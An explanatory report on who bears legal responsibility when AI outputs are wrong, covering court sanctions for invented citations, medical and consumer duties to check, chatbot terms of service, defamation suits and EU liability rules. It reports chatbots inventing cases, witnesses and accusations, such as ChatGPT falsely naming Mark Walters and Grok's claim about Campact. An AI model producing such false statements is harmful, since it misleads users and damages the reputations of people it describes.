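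Penalties have since ranged from a warning to the loss of the right to practise. In March 2026, in *Prososki v. Regan*, the Nebraska Supreme Court struck out a husband's brief in a divorce case and dismissed his appeal. His lawyer denied using AI and blamed a cracked laptop screen and filing the wrong draft. The tracker Legal AI Governance counts 57 defective citations in the brief and reports that the lawyer was suspended in April. In November Ohio's highest court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had been dishonest about four invented cases. The penalty was also for neglecting clients and making other false statements, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

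Checking that each case existed would have caught only some of the errors in *Prososki*. Many of the cases were real, but the quotations from them were invented or the decisions did not support the argument. The brief cited "Kennedy v. Kennedy" five times, and a case of that name exists, but it has a different citation and concerns a different subject. The Nebraska Supreme Court noted that a simple search, including one of the state's free online library, would have exposed the problems. It also held that failing to review a brief adequately can meet the "knowingly" requirement in the rule against making false statements to a court, so a Nebraska lawyer who never checked a case can't defend herself by saying she didn't know it was invented.

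Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is the database most often used to measure the problem of AI hallucinations in legal filings. It listed 129 cases in about May 2025, as reported in The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 912 in late January 2026. By 4 June there were 1,545, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). By 10 October there were 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill. The list grew by about five cases a day both from late January to June and from June to October, which is faster than in 2025.

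The database shows that the problem persists and how courts respond to it, but not how often lawyers file invented authorities. It includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It omits invented cases that nobody noticed or that the parties dealt with before a ruling. There is also no total number of filings to compare the count with. The count rises when lawyers make more mistakes, but also when judges look harder or readers report more cases.

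Even the role of AI is usually inferred. In a January 2026 copy of the database, only three of the 50 most recent entries name a specific tool, and 44 list the tool as "Implied".

Counts for Britain are much smaller. Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), kept by a London barrister, reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with a victim's mother into a statement that would make a judge weep and secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way.

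### A prosecutor's invented precedent

In April 2026 a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, reviewed the case of a boy accused of committing rape when he was 11. She decided to continue the prosecution, and her written reasons relied three times on *R v J*, a Court of Appeal decision that did not exist. A more senior prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. The boy's lawyers discovered the error after the CPS disclosed the reasons to them on 7 October (Bot Mutiny, *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution*, 2026).

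The prosecutor then explained that she had meant a real decision from 2009, *R v JTB*. The boy's lawyers replied that the principles she had drawn from *R v J* weren't in that case either. In its judgment of 29 October, [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin), the High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but let the decision to prosecute stand. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judges asked whether the principles in her reasons were wrong in law, whatever source she had given, and found that they were not.

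The judgment doesn't establish where *R v J* came from. The Guardian reported that it understood the prosecutor had taken it from an AI answer during an internet search. If so, she may not have thought of herself as using a chatbot. According to *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, the CPS already required a person to check AI results, and after the case it reminded staff to take case law only from reliable legal sources. The CPS had also put invented cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal, but those errors came to light before the hearing.

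### A murder appeal with invented witnesses

In New Mexico, the lawyer Stephen Aarons had ChatGPT summarise a trial for his appeal of a client's murder conviction. His brief included testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, one of them a police officer named Michelle Amarillo. It also attributed false testimony to real people, including a claim by one man that the defendant had threatened him, and misrepresented two of the state Supreme Court's decisions. These details come from the court's order in *State v. Sandoval*, as described in Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026).

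Aarons needed to compare the summary with the trial transcript, because a search of legal databases would not have exposed the witnesses. He admitted that he hadn't, and told the justices he had assumed ChatGPT would produce a "bulletproof summary of proceedings". *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court* (Olaque, 2026) reports that one justice asked whether he followed the news, since lawyers' trouble with hallucinations was a prominent story every day. Ignorance of the risk is much harder to call reasonable now than in early 2023, when it was perhaps understandable.

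Scarcella (2026) reported in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* that the court held Aarons in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him for discipline. The court found that he had shown a lack of remorse and of concern for his client, whom he hadn't told about the errors. Aarons told Scarcella that he was remorseful and had made an honest mistake.

### A duty that doesn't depend on AI

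On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, another criminal appeal. The defence lawyer accepted that two cases in her brief didn't exist and that she had not checked enough. She couldn't explain how they got there, but said nobody had used generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court did not try to settle whether anyone had. It struck out the two citations and the arguments that depended on them, referred her for discipline, and repeated that lawyers must verify their authorities whether or not they use AI.

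This approach saves courts a difficult investigation, since a lawyer's denial is hard to prove or disprove. It also stops lawyers from escaping responsibility by blaming the software. But it means that a ruling on false citations is often poor evidence about AI. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) found that a tracker of AI incidents had listed *State v. Smith* with generative AI as the system involved. The tracker's rules excluded judgments that don't establish where the false citations came from, and the entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial.

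Some courts ask whether lawyers used AI. Legal AI Governance reports that since December 2024, the federal district court in Nebraska has required lawyers to certify with every brief either that they did not use generative AI or that a person who signed the brief has checked the text. Another approach is to require lawyers to verify that the authorities in every filing exist and are accurately cited. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes one such change to a state's court rules. This approach fits the duty better because it also covers a lawyer who copies an invented case from a search page or a colleague.

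### Drafters, signatories, local counsel and firms

Often one lawyer produces the false citations and others sign or file them. Under Rule 11 a court can sanction any lawyer, firm or party responsible for the violation, and a firm normally shares responsibility for what its lawyers do. Courts have nevertheless divided the blame quite differently:

| Case | Lawyer who used AI | Other lawyers | Firm |
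|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023) | Shared a $5,000 penalty | Signatory shared the same penalty | Shared the same penalty |
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (Wyoming, 2025) | Fined $3,000 and removed from the case | A colleague and the local counsel fined $1,000 each | No sanction |
| *Lacey v. State Farm* (California, 2025) | No personal sanction | No personal sanction | Two firms ordered to pay $31,100 |
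| *Johnson v. Dunn* (Alabama, 2025) | Reprimanded, removed from the case and referred to the state bar | Two colleagues treated the same way | No sanction |

In *Wadsworth*, the colleague and the local counsel let the drafter add their signatures to a motion they hadn't read. Local counsel is a lawyer admitted in the district who works with lawyers from elsewhere. The judge held that none of them could delegate the duty that comes with a signature, though the drafter was more to blame. A signature would give a court little assurance if it only meant that the signatory trusted the drafter.

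In *Lacey*, a lawyer at one firm used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to a second firm, which worked it into a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations, and about nine of the 27 were wrong. The retired judge handling the dispute noticed the errors only because he found some of the cases persuasive and looked them up. He treated the failure as collective and made the firms pay. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, by contrast, the judge released the firm because it had responded properly and had taken reasonable precautions, which its lawyers ignored. She also doubted that fines were enough to deter lawyers.

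The legal basis for a sanction can also be contested. In the Arizona case *Mavy*, a magistrate judge found that a visiting lawyer had broken Rule 11 by failing to verify her citations, and imposed several sanctions. Charlotin records that the court later reversed them all but then, on other grounds, reinstated two, striking out the brief and withdrawing the lawyer's permission to appear in the case. As a preventive measure, an Indiana court instead ordered lawyers who had cited two invented cases to hire local counsel.

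The law partly protects clients. A federal court can't fine a client under Rule 11 for bad legal arguments if a lawyer represents him. But the husband in *Prososki* lost his appeal because of a brief he hadn't written. In fairness to him, the judges checked the record for obvious errors, and found none.

### People without a lawyer

Rule 11 also applies to people who represent themselves. But what counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on the circumstances, and judges tend to be more lenient with people who have no lawyer. Of the 50 entries in the January copy of the database, 28 concerned such people, and courts gave 16 of them a warning. Five of the 21 entries for lawyers in private practice or similar roles record a warning. The comparison is rough, since the errors differed in seriousness and some cases were unfinished.

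Courts are not always lenient with people who represent themselves. In the same group of cases, one self-represented person had to pay $500, another had filings struck out, and a judge recommended dismissing a third person's claim for good. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a Missouri court ordered a man to pay $10,000 towards his opponent's legal fees after he filed a brief with 22 invented citations. He said he had hired an online consultant who claimed to be a lawyer and charged less than 1% of the usual cost.

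An English tax tribunal was more lenient in *Harber* (2023). A taxpayer appealing against a penalty had cited nine invented decisions, and the tribunal accepted that she hadn't known they were false or how to check them. She still lost, because her real arguments failed. Similarly, if the tenant cited the old four-week rule in court, the judge might well forgive the mistake but would still apply the two-month rule.

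### Physicians

Physicians don't certify that their sources are accurate. A patient who sues must show that the physician fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. In the United States, the standard is generally what a reasonably competent physician would have done in the same situation. Under *Bolam* (1957), English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept the physician's conduct. Since *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also be logically defensible.

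The required check therefore depends on the task. A physician who asks a chatbot for the dose of an unfamiliar drug can look it up in a standard reference within a minute, and few competent colleagues would defend skipping that step. If she uses an image classifier, she can't recompute its output, but she can look at the scan. The standard concerns what physicians ought to do, so she can't excuse herself just by citing experiments in which most radiologists followed wrong suggestions.

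A physician's duty to check is narrower than a lawyer's because a malpractice claim requires proof of injury. If a physician follows a chatbot without checking and the patient comes to no harm, the patient normally has no malpractice claim, although a regulator could still act. By contrast, a court criticised the Crown prosecutor in a public judgment even though the invented precedent she cited had no effect.

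The standard also influences which advice physicians follow. Suppose an AI system recommends five times the usual dose of a cancer drug. If the physician follows it and the patient is harmed, she could be sued. If she gives the usual dose and the patient dies, she is probably safe from liability even if the AI was right, because she followed accepted practice. The legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen pointed out in JAMA in 2019 that this encourages physicians to use AI to confirm what they already planned to do. A physician who does that will avoid some of the AI's errors but also lose much of its benefit. The incentive will change if following AI advice becomes accepted practice.

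Professional guidance leaves responsibility with the physician. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents American medical regulators, advised in 2024 that a physician who uses AI is responsible for responding appropriately to its recommendations and should be able to explain why she followed or rejected them. Britain's General Medical Council also holds doctors responsible for decisions they take with AI. Since 2016, American law has exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device, on condition that the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on them.

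### Consumers

No general rule requires a consumer to check what a chatbot tells her. The EU's AI Act, for example, places duties on deployers but excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. But a consumer can still bear the consequences of a wrong answer. If a tenant gives four weeks' notice because a chatbot told her that was enough, and the law requires two months, she still owes her landlord rent for the full two months.

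She could try to recover the money from whoever supplied the answer. A claim for careless advice usually requires that the supplier owed her a duty of care and that she relied on the advice reasonably, and the supplier's terms of use may also matter. Whether her reliance was reasonable depends on who gave the advice and for what purpose. She has a good argument if the letting agency that manages her flat offers a chatbot for questions about its tenancies, and a weaker one if she asked a general chatbot that displayed a warning. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal found that a passenger had reasonably relied on the airline's chatbot, and saw no reason why he should have checked its answer against another page of the same website.

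Even if she wins, a court may reduce her damages because she was partly at fault. Under an English statute of 1945, the court reduces them by whatever it thinks fair given her share of the responsibility. If she lost £1,200 in rent and the court held her one-quarter responsible for not looking up the rule, she would receive £900. In many American states, a claimant who is more than half to blame recovers nothing, and in a few, any fault can defeat a negligence claim.

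Failing to check doesn't always count against a claimant. In *Redgrave v. Hurd* (1881), a man agreed to buy a house and a share in a solicitor's practice after the seller overstated the practice's income. He could have discovered the truth from papers the seller offered him, but the court let him out of the contract. In *Gran Gelato* (1992), an English judge refused to reduce a buyer's damages for the seller's careless answers about a lease, because the seller had intended the buyer to rely on them. The tenant could argue the same about the letting agency, which put a chatbot on its website so that people would use the chatbot's answers.

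Consumers have to take care with some documents, such as tax returns. In the United Kingdom, someone who copies a chatbot's mistake into her tax return owes any tax she underpaid as a result. If she failed to take reasonable care, the tax authority can add a penalty of up to 30% of that tax.

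## When do developers and deployers answer for a wrong output?

A developer seldom has to compensate a user who lost money by acting on a wrong answer. Its terms of service disclaim accuracy and cap its liability, and product liability law mostly does not cover purely financial losses. A deployer that answers customers through its own chatbot is more likely to be liable, because a court may treat the chatbot's statements as the company's own. Liability is also more likely when an output injures someone or falsely accuses a person who never agreed to any terms.

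### Terms for individual users

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft do not warrant that the output of their consumer services is accurate. The table compares their terms for American users, using OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Google's general terms (2026) and Microsoft's Copilot terms (2025). The last column shows whether a private user must indemnify the company against other people's claims.

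| Company | What the user should do | Most the company will pay | Private user indemnifies the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Evaluate output before using or sharing it | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | No |
| Anthropic | Not rely on output without independently confirming it | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Yes |
| Google | Not rely on the services for professional advice | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is more | No |
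| Microsoft | Check information before deciding or acting | One month's fee, or $10 if the service is free | Yes |

Microsoft's cap comes from the 2025 edition of the Microsoft Services Agreement, its general consumer contract, which also covers Copilot.

Suppose an American tenant has paid $20 a month for a chatbot for a year and loses $1,500 in rent because of a wrong answer. She could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or Google, $120 from Anthropic and $20 from Microsoft. She might well get nothing, because she would have to show that the company broke its contract or was careless, and none of the four promised her a correct answer. OpenAI and Google also exclude indirect losses, which could include her rent, and Anthropic excludes both direct and indirect losses. These caps and exclusions apply only as far as the law allows.

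Companies' terms differ in how strictly they tell users to check output. OpenAI requires users to evaluate output, with human review where appropriate. It also forbids them to use output about a person for decisions on matters such as housing, credit or employment, so a landlord who screens applicants with a personal ChatGPT account breaks the terms even if he checks the output carefully. Anthropic warns users that detailed output can look accurate when it isn't. Google's general terms, which cover its search engine and maps as well as its AI products, impose no general duty to check. When an AI agent acts for a user, Anthropic holds the user responsible for the agent's actions, and Microsoft makes the user "solely responsible" for the results.

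Because Copilot users indemnify Microsoft, someone who posts a false statement from Copilot could owe Microsoft its legal costs if the person the statement describes sues the company. OpenAI and Google ask only businesses and organisations for such an indemnity.

OpenAI and Microsoft also require most American users to take disputes to private arbitration and to give up class actions, in which many people sue together. OpenAI lets new users opt out of arbitration within 30 days, and either side can still go to small claims court. For a claim worth $100, the ban on class actions may matter more than the cap, since few people would pursue that sum alone.

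### Copilot "for entertainment purposes only"

Microsoft's Copilot terms of October 2025 include the sentence "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only." Users noticed it in 2026 and mocked it online because Microsoft was building Copilot into much of Windows. ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'* found similar wording in versions going back to 2023. Microsoft told PCMag that the phrase dated from Copilot's launch as a search companion in Bing, and that the company would change the wording in its next update.

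Microsoft (2026) revised its general consumer agreement on 30 September 2026. Its summary of the main changes lists a renamed Copilot section and a clearer account of which versions the agreement covers. It doesn't list the entertainment clause, which is in the separate Copilot terms. That clause may soon apply to no product. The Israeli news site ynet reported that week that Microsoft would merge consumer Copilot into its business product, and the Copilot terms generally don't apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot.

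The clause probably gave Microsoft little extra protection. In the same terms, Microsoft already disclaimed every warranty and told people to check Copilot's information before making decisions, advice that makes little sense if the product is only for entertainment. A judge deciding what customers could reasonably expect would also look at how Microsoft advertised the product.

### Terms for businesses

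Business customers get somewhat better terms, but not on accuracy. In its 2025 business agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will broadly match their documentation, but makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating the output. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer must decide whether outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them. Both companies cap most claims at the customer's fees for the previous 12 months, with no minimum sum. The cap does not apply to the copyright indemnities.

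If the letting agency pays £50 a month for the model behind its chatbot, and ten tenants each lose £1,200 because of the old four-week rule, the agency could owe £12,000 and recover at most £600 from the developer. The developer's liability depends on what the agency paid, however much harm the answers did.

Anthropic also requires business customers to tell their own users not to rely on factual statements without independently checking them. So the agency may be displaying a warning because its contract with its supplier requires one. Whether that warning would protect the agency depends on the law governing its dealings with the tenant.

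OpenAI's business customers must also cover its costs if someone sues it over an application they built. Anthropic's customers must cover only claims about the data they supplied or about prohibited uses.

The developer's terms for medical work resemble professional rules. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, users of ChatGPT for Healthcare should always verify its information and exercise independent judgment, and should not rely primarily or solely on the output. American law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device on a similar condition.

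### Where consumer law limits the terms

American law lets companies disclaim most warranties by supplying a service "as is", though some states restrict this for consumers. European law gives companies less freedom to do so. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* are a separate contract for people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI's *Terms of Use updates* describes a commitment to provide its services with reasonable skill and care. This commitment covers how OpenAI works but doesn't guarantee any particular answer, and even a carefully built and tested model can give a tenant the wrong notice period.

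In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a trader from excluding liability for a service that it performed without reasonable care. The trader may cap that liability, but the cap must be fair and can't be lower than the price the consumer paid. The trader can't exclude or limit liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

EU law also protects many people who use a free service and supply personal data instead of paying. Under a 2019 directive on digital content, a service must have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect. A supplier can fall short of that standard only if it specifically tells the consumer how the service differs and the consumer expressly and separately accepts the difference. One sentence in a long set of terms wouldn't be enough. But the supplier could reply that nobody can reasonably expect a chatbot to be right every time. The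 directive also leaves compensation for losses, such as extra rent, to national law.

English courts considered disclaimers of careless advice long before chatbots existed. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a valuer inspected a house for a mortgage lender and missed a serious defect. The House of Lords held the valuer liable to the buyer, who had relied on his report, despite a disclaimer. The judges considered whether it was practical for her to get advice elsewhere, how difficult the valuer's task was, and who could more easily bear the loss or insure against it.

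If a tenant relied on a general chatbot, some of those considerations support holding the AI company responsible and others don't. The company can spread losses over millions of customers, while she bears hers alone. But she could have looked up the rule for free on Shelter's website, and answering any question from anyone is much harder than valuing one house.

### An airline and its chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying his ticket. He bought tickets at the normal price and applied, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. The chatbot's reply had included a link to the page with the correct policy.

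Moffatt brought a claim for negligent misrepresentation before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. He had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue and careless, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website.

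Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on the linked page. Rivers answered that the airline hadn't explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The reasoning about checking is persuasive well beyond airlines, because a customer who finds two conflicting statements from the same company can't tell which is wrong. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a weak precedent, though, because small claims rulings don't bind other courts and Air Canada put up little defense. It referred to its contract terms, for example, but never produced the relevant part. Rivers also didn't have to decide whether a prominent warning beside the chatbot would have changed the result.

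### When a chatbot defames someone

Defamation is the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. The victim often has no contract with the developer, so a liability cap doesn't bind them. But a warning to the reader may still help the developer's defense, as it did in *Walters v. OpenAI*.

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The summary it produced falsely described the suit as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun rights group. The suit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl doubted the answer, soon found that it was false, and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for the company without a trial.

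The court gave several reasons for ruling in OpenAI's favor, each sufficient on its own. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had responded that it couldn't open the link he gave it, and OpenAI had warned users about false output. Second, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, and as a public figure he had to meet an even higher standard. Third, he had suffered no harm he could recover damages for, since the only person who read the accusation hadn't believed it.

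Riehl was an unusually sceptical reader who had the real lawsuit at hand, so *Walters* doesn't establish that a general warning protects a developer in every case. The developer would have a much harder case if a reader believed a similar accusation and cancelled a contract because of it.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 after Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts because of the statement, and puts its losses at $110 million to $210 million. Google replied that it had corrected the error quickly. The case was still pending in November 2025.

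Unlike Walters, Wolf River can point to lost customers and, if the court treats it as a private company rather than a public figure, needs to prove only negligence to recover its actual losses. Google's warnings may also be less conspicuous. The Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that, for health questions, a warning appeared only after people clicked "Show more", in small, light type below the additional text. If Google labelled summaries about companies in the same way, a court would find it harder to assume that readers had seen the warning.

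Other American suits have ended without a ruling on who was responsible. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft after Bing confused him with a man convicted of a terrorism offence, and a federal court in Maryland sent his claim to arbitration in 2024. Meta settled with the activist Robby Starbuck in August 2025, and that October he sued Google for at least $15 million over false accusations he attributes to its models. By the end of 2025, no American jury had decided a defamation claim against an AI developer.

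A German court acted much faster. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim order against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, after its chatbot Grok posted on X that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. Campact says it is funded by donations. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement and barred the company from repeating it, with a fine of up to €250,000 if it did.

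The German and American results differ partly because the claimants wanted different things. Campact wanted the false statement to stop, and a German court can order that without finding the speaker at fault. Walters wanted damages, which in the United States require proof of fault. The German order was only interim, so it doesn't settle how German courts will treat private chatbot conversations or claims for money.

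### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive to cover software. The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive continues to govern older products. Under both, the injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

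The preamble lists AI systems among the software that the new rules cover, whether the software runs on a device or over the internet. The rules do not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that sells an AI product under its own name can count as the manufacturer even if another company built the model. The model's developer may then be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component.

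A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can rightly expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it and the possible effects of any ability to learn after its release. The preamble states that warnings alone can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A warning to check important information would therefore carry less weight than it did in *Walters*.

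The revised directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once the claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption.

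However, the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data. It does not cover property used only for work or data used for work. Lost wages are covered if they follow from an injury, but the preamble expressly excludes "pure economic loss", which is money lost without any of these harms. A tenant in Berlin who pays extra rent because of a chatbot's answer therefore has no claim under the directive, even if the chatbot is defective.

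Even a physical injury may fall outside the directive if a court treats the output as information. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The revised directive's preamble also states that information is not a product.

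A wrong dose from a chatbot could be treated like the newspaper's advice or as a software malfunction. The second view seems stronger for a program built to calculate doses, because its job is to produce the right number. A general chatbot that answers a question about horseradish is closer to the newspaper. No court has yet had to choose between these views under the new rules.

American courts have also had to decide whether information counts as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the book's contents weren't a product. The same court accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, comparing them to a compass. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, but only where they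 concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas expressed in it.

Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can't use its terms of service to exclude liability. But a court can reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault, which could include failing to check the output. A manufacturer may also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though EU countries can restrict this defence.

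### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires supervision of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, score borrowers or grade exams. A letting agency's chatbot that only answers questions about notice periods would normally not count as high-risk.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

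Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Both articles were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

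Reviewers who know about automation bias can still miss errors, and flawed advice misled even the trained physicians in Pakistan. A hospital could therefore assign trained staff, as Article 26 requires, and still let many errors through. Whether two independent reviewers do better depends on how often they miss the same errors.

Companies that break these duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). The Act doesn't entitle the injured person to compensation, so she needs to claim under another law. The breach may help her claim, because breaking a mandatory safety rule can trigger the presumption under the Product Liability Directive that the product was defective.

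In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a further law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on carelessness. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. Claimants would still have had to establish the fault, but they could have claimed for any kind of loss that national law compensates, which in some countries includes purely financial loss. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Someone who loses only money must still rely on national contract and negligence law.

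### American state laws

Several American states no longer let companies escape liability by blaming an AI system. In Utah, since May 2024, a company accused of breaking certain consumer protection laws can't defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the unlawful statement. California has gone further since January 2026 by barring any defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. California's rule would defeat an argument like Air Canada's, but the claimant must still prove the rest of her case, and the defendant can still argue that she was partly to blame.

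Since January 2025, California has also required clinics to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person when they use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Clinics may omit both if a licensed health professional has read and reviewed the message. The law doesn't specify how thorough that review must be, so a clinic might drop the disclaimer after a quick glance that misses an error.

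### Who pays

The result depends mainly on who gave the answer and what kind of harm followed. The table assumes that the output was wrong and that the person acted on it without checking, except in the defamation case, where other people read it.

| Situation | Who probably bears the loss | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| A tenant in England asks a general chatbot about notice and loses a month's rent | The tenant | Proof that the developer was careless, if its cap is unfair or high enough to matter |
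| She asks her letting agency's chatbot instead | The agency, which can recover little from the developer | A prominent warning, or a finding that she was partly at fault |
| An AI summary tells an American company's customers that it faces a fraud suit, and they leave | The developer if it was negligent, otherwise the company | Clear warnings, or a finding that the company is a public figure |
| Dosing software sold in the EU after 9 December 2026 recommends too much of a drug and injures a patient | The software's manufacturer, and perhaps the hospital if its staff were careless | A ruling that the dose was information rather than part of the product |

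## Does a duty to check shift risk onto individuals?

A duty to check puts risk on the wrong person when she can't find the error and somebody else could easily have prevented it. That is roughly the position of a programmer whose coding assistant reproduces someone's licensed code. But a lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing could have looked it up in a minute, and lawyers had to check their citations long before chatbots existed. Most users are somewhere between the two.

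The argument that the duty shifts risk onto individuals has four premises:

1. The job of checking falls on an individual. Court rules give it to lawyers, and terms of service give it to nearly everyone else.
2. She often can't do it well. People catch typing errors far more often than errors that take knowledge to see.
3. Other people control most of the error rate. A user can ask a clearer question, but only the developer can retrain the model, and only the deployer can replace the old documents that its chatbot searches.
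4. The loss stays with her. The tenant who relied on "four weeks" pays the extra rent, and the company that supplied the answer usually owes her little or nothing.

If all this is true, the companies that decide how reliable a system is don't bear the losses from its errors, which fall on people who can do little about them. But risk has shifted to those people only if someone else bore it before. It would shift to a tenant who used to ask a solicitor, because she could sue the solicitor over careless advice. A tenant who used to ask a friend couldn't sue, so she is no worse off with a chatbot that is as reliable as the friend.

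### Ironies of automation

The idea that checking can be an unreasonable job is much older than chatbots. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described what happens to industrial plant operators when a computer takes over routine control. Designers who consider people unreliable automate as much as they can. Operators are left with whatever the designers couldn't automate, and also have to watch the computer and step in when it fails.

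People can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Operators who rarely control an automated plant also lose the skill, yet they have to take over when something is wrong and they need more skill than usual. Making them write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The company installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operators do, but the company still expects them to judge whether those decisions are right, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

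Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get so little practice in ordinary work. If the same is true of generative models, better models won't necessarily make human review cheaper.

The tenant's task is easier than the plant operator's in one respect, because she has only one answer to check and can take a week over it. Bainbridge's account best fits people who review a steady stream of mostly correct output, such as the letting agency's staff or a programmer approving an agent's commands. One remedy Bainbridge suggested was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, and reviewers could similarly answer some questions themselves.

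### The moral crumple zone

A person can also be blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared such a person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the death of Elaine Herzberg. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck her as she crossed a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car's software failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. The car was a modified Volvo, and Volvo's own safety features would probably have stopped it in time, but they were off whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against Vasquez.

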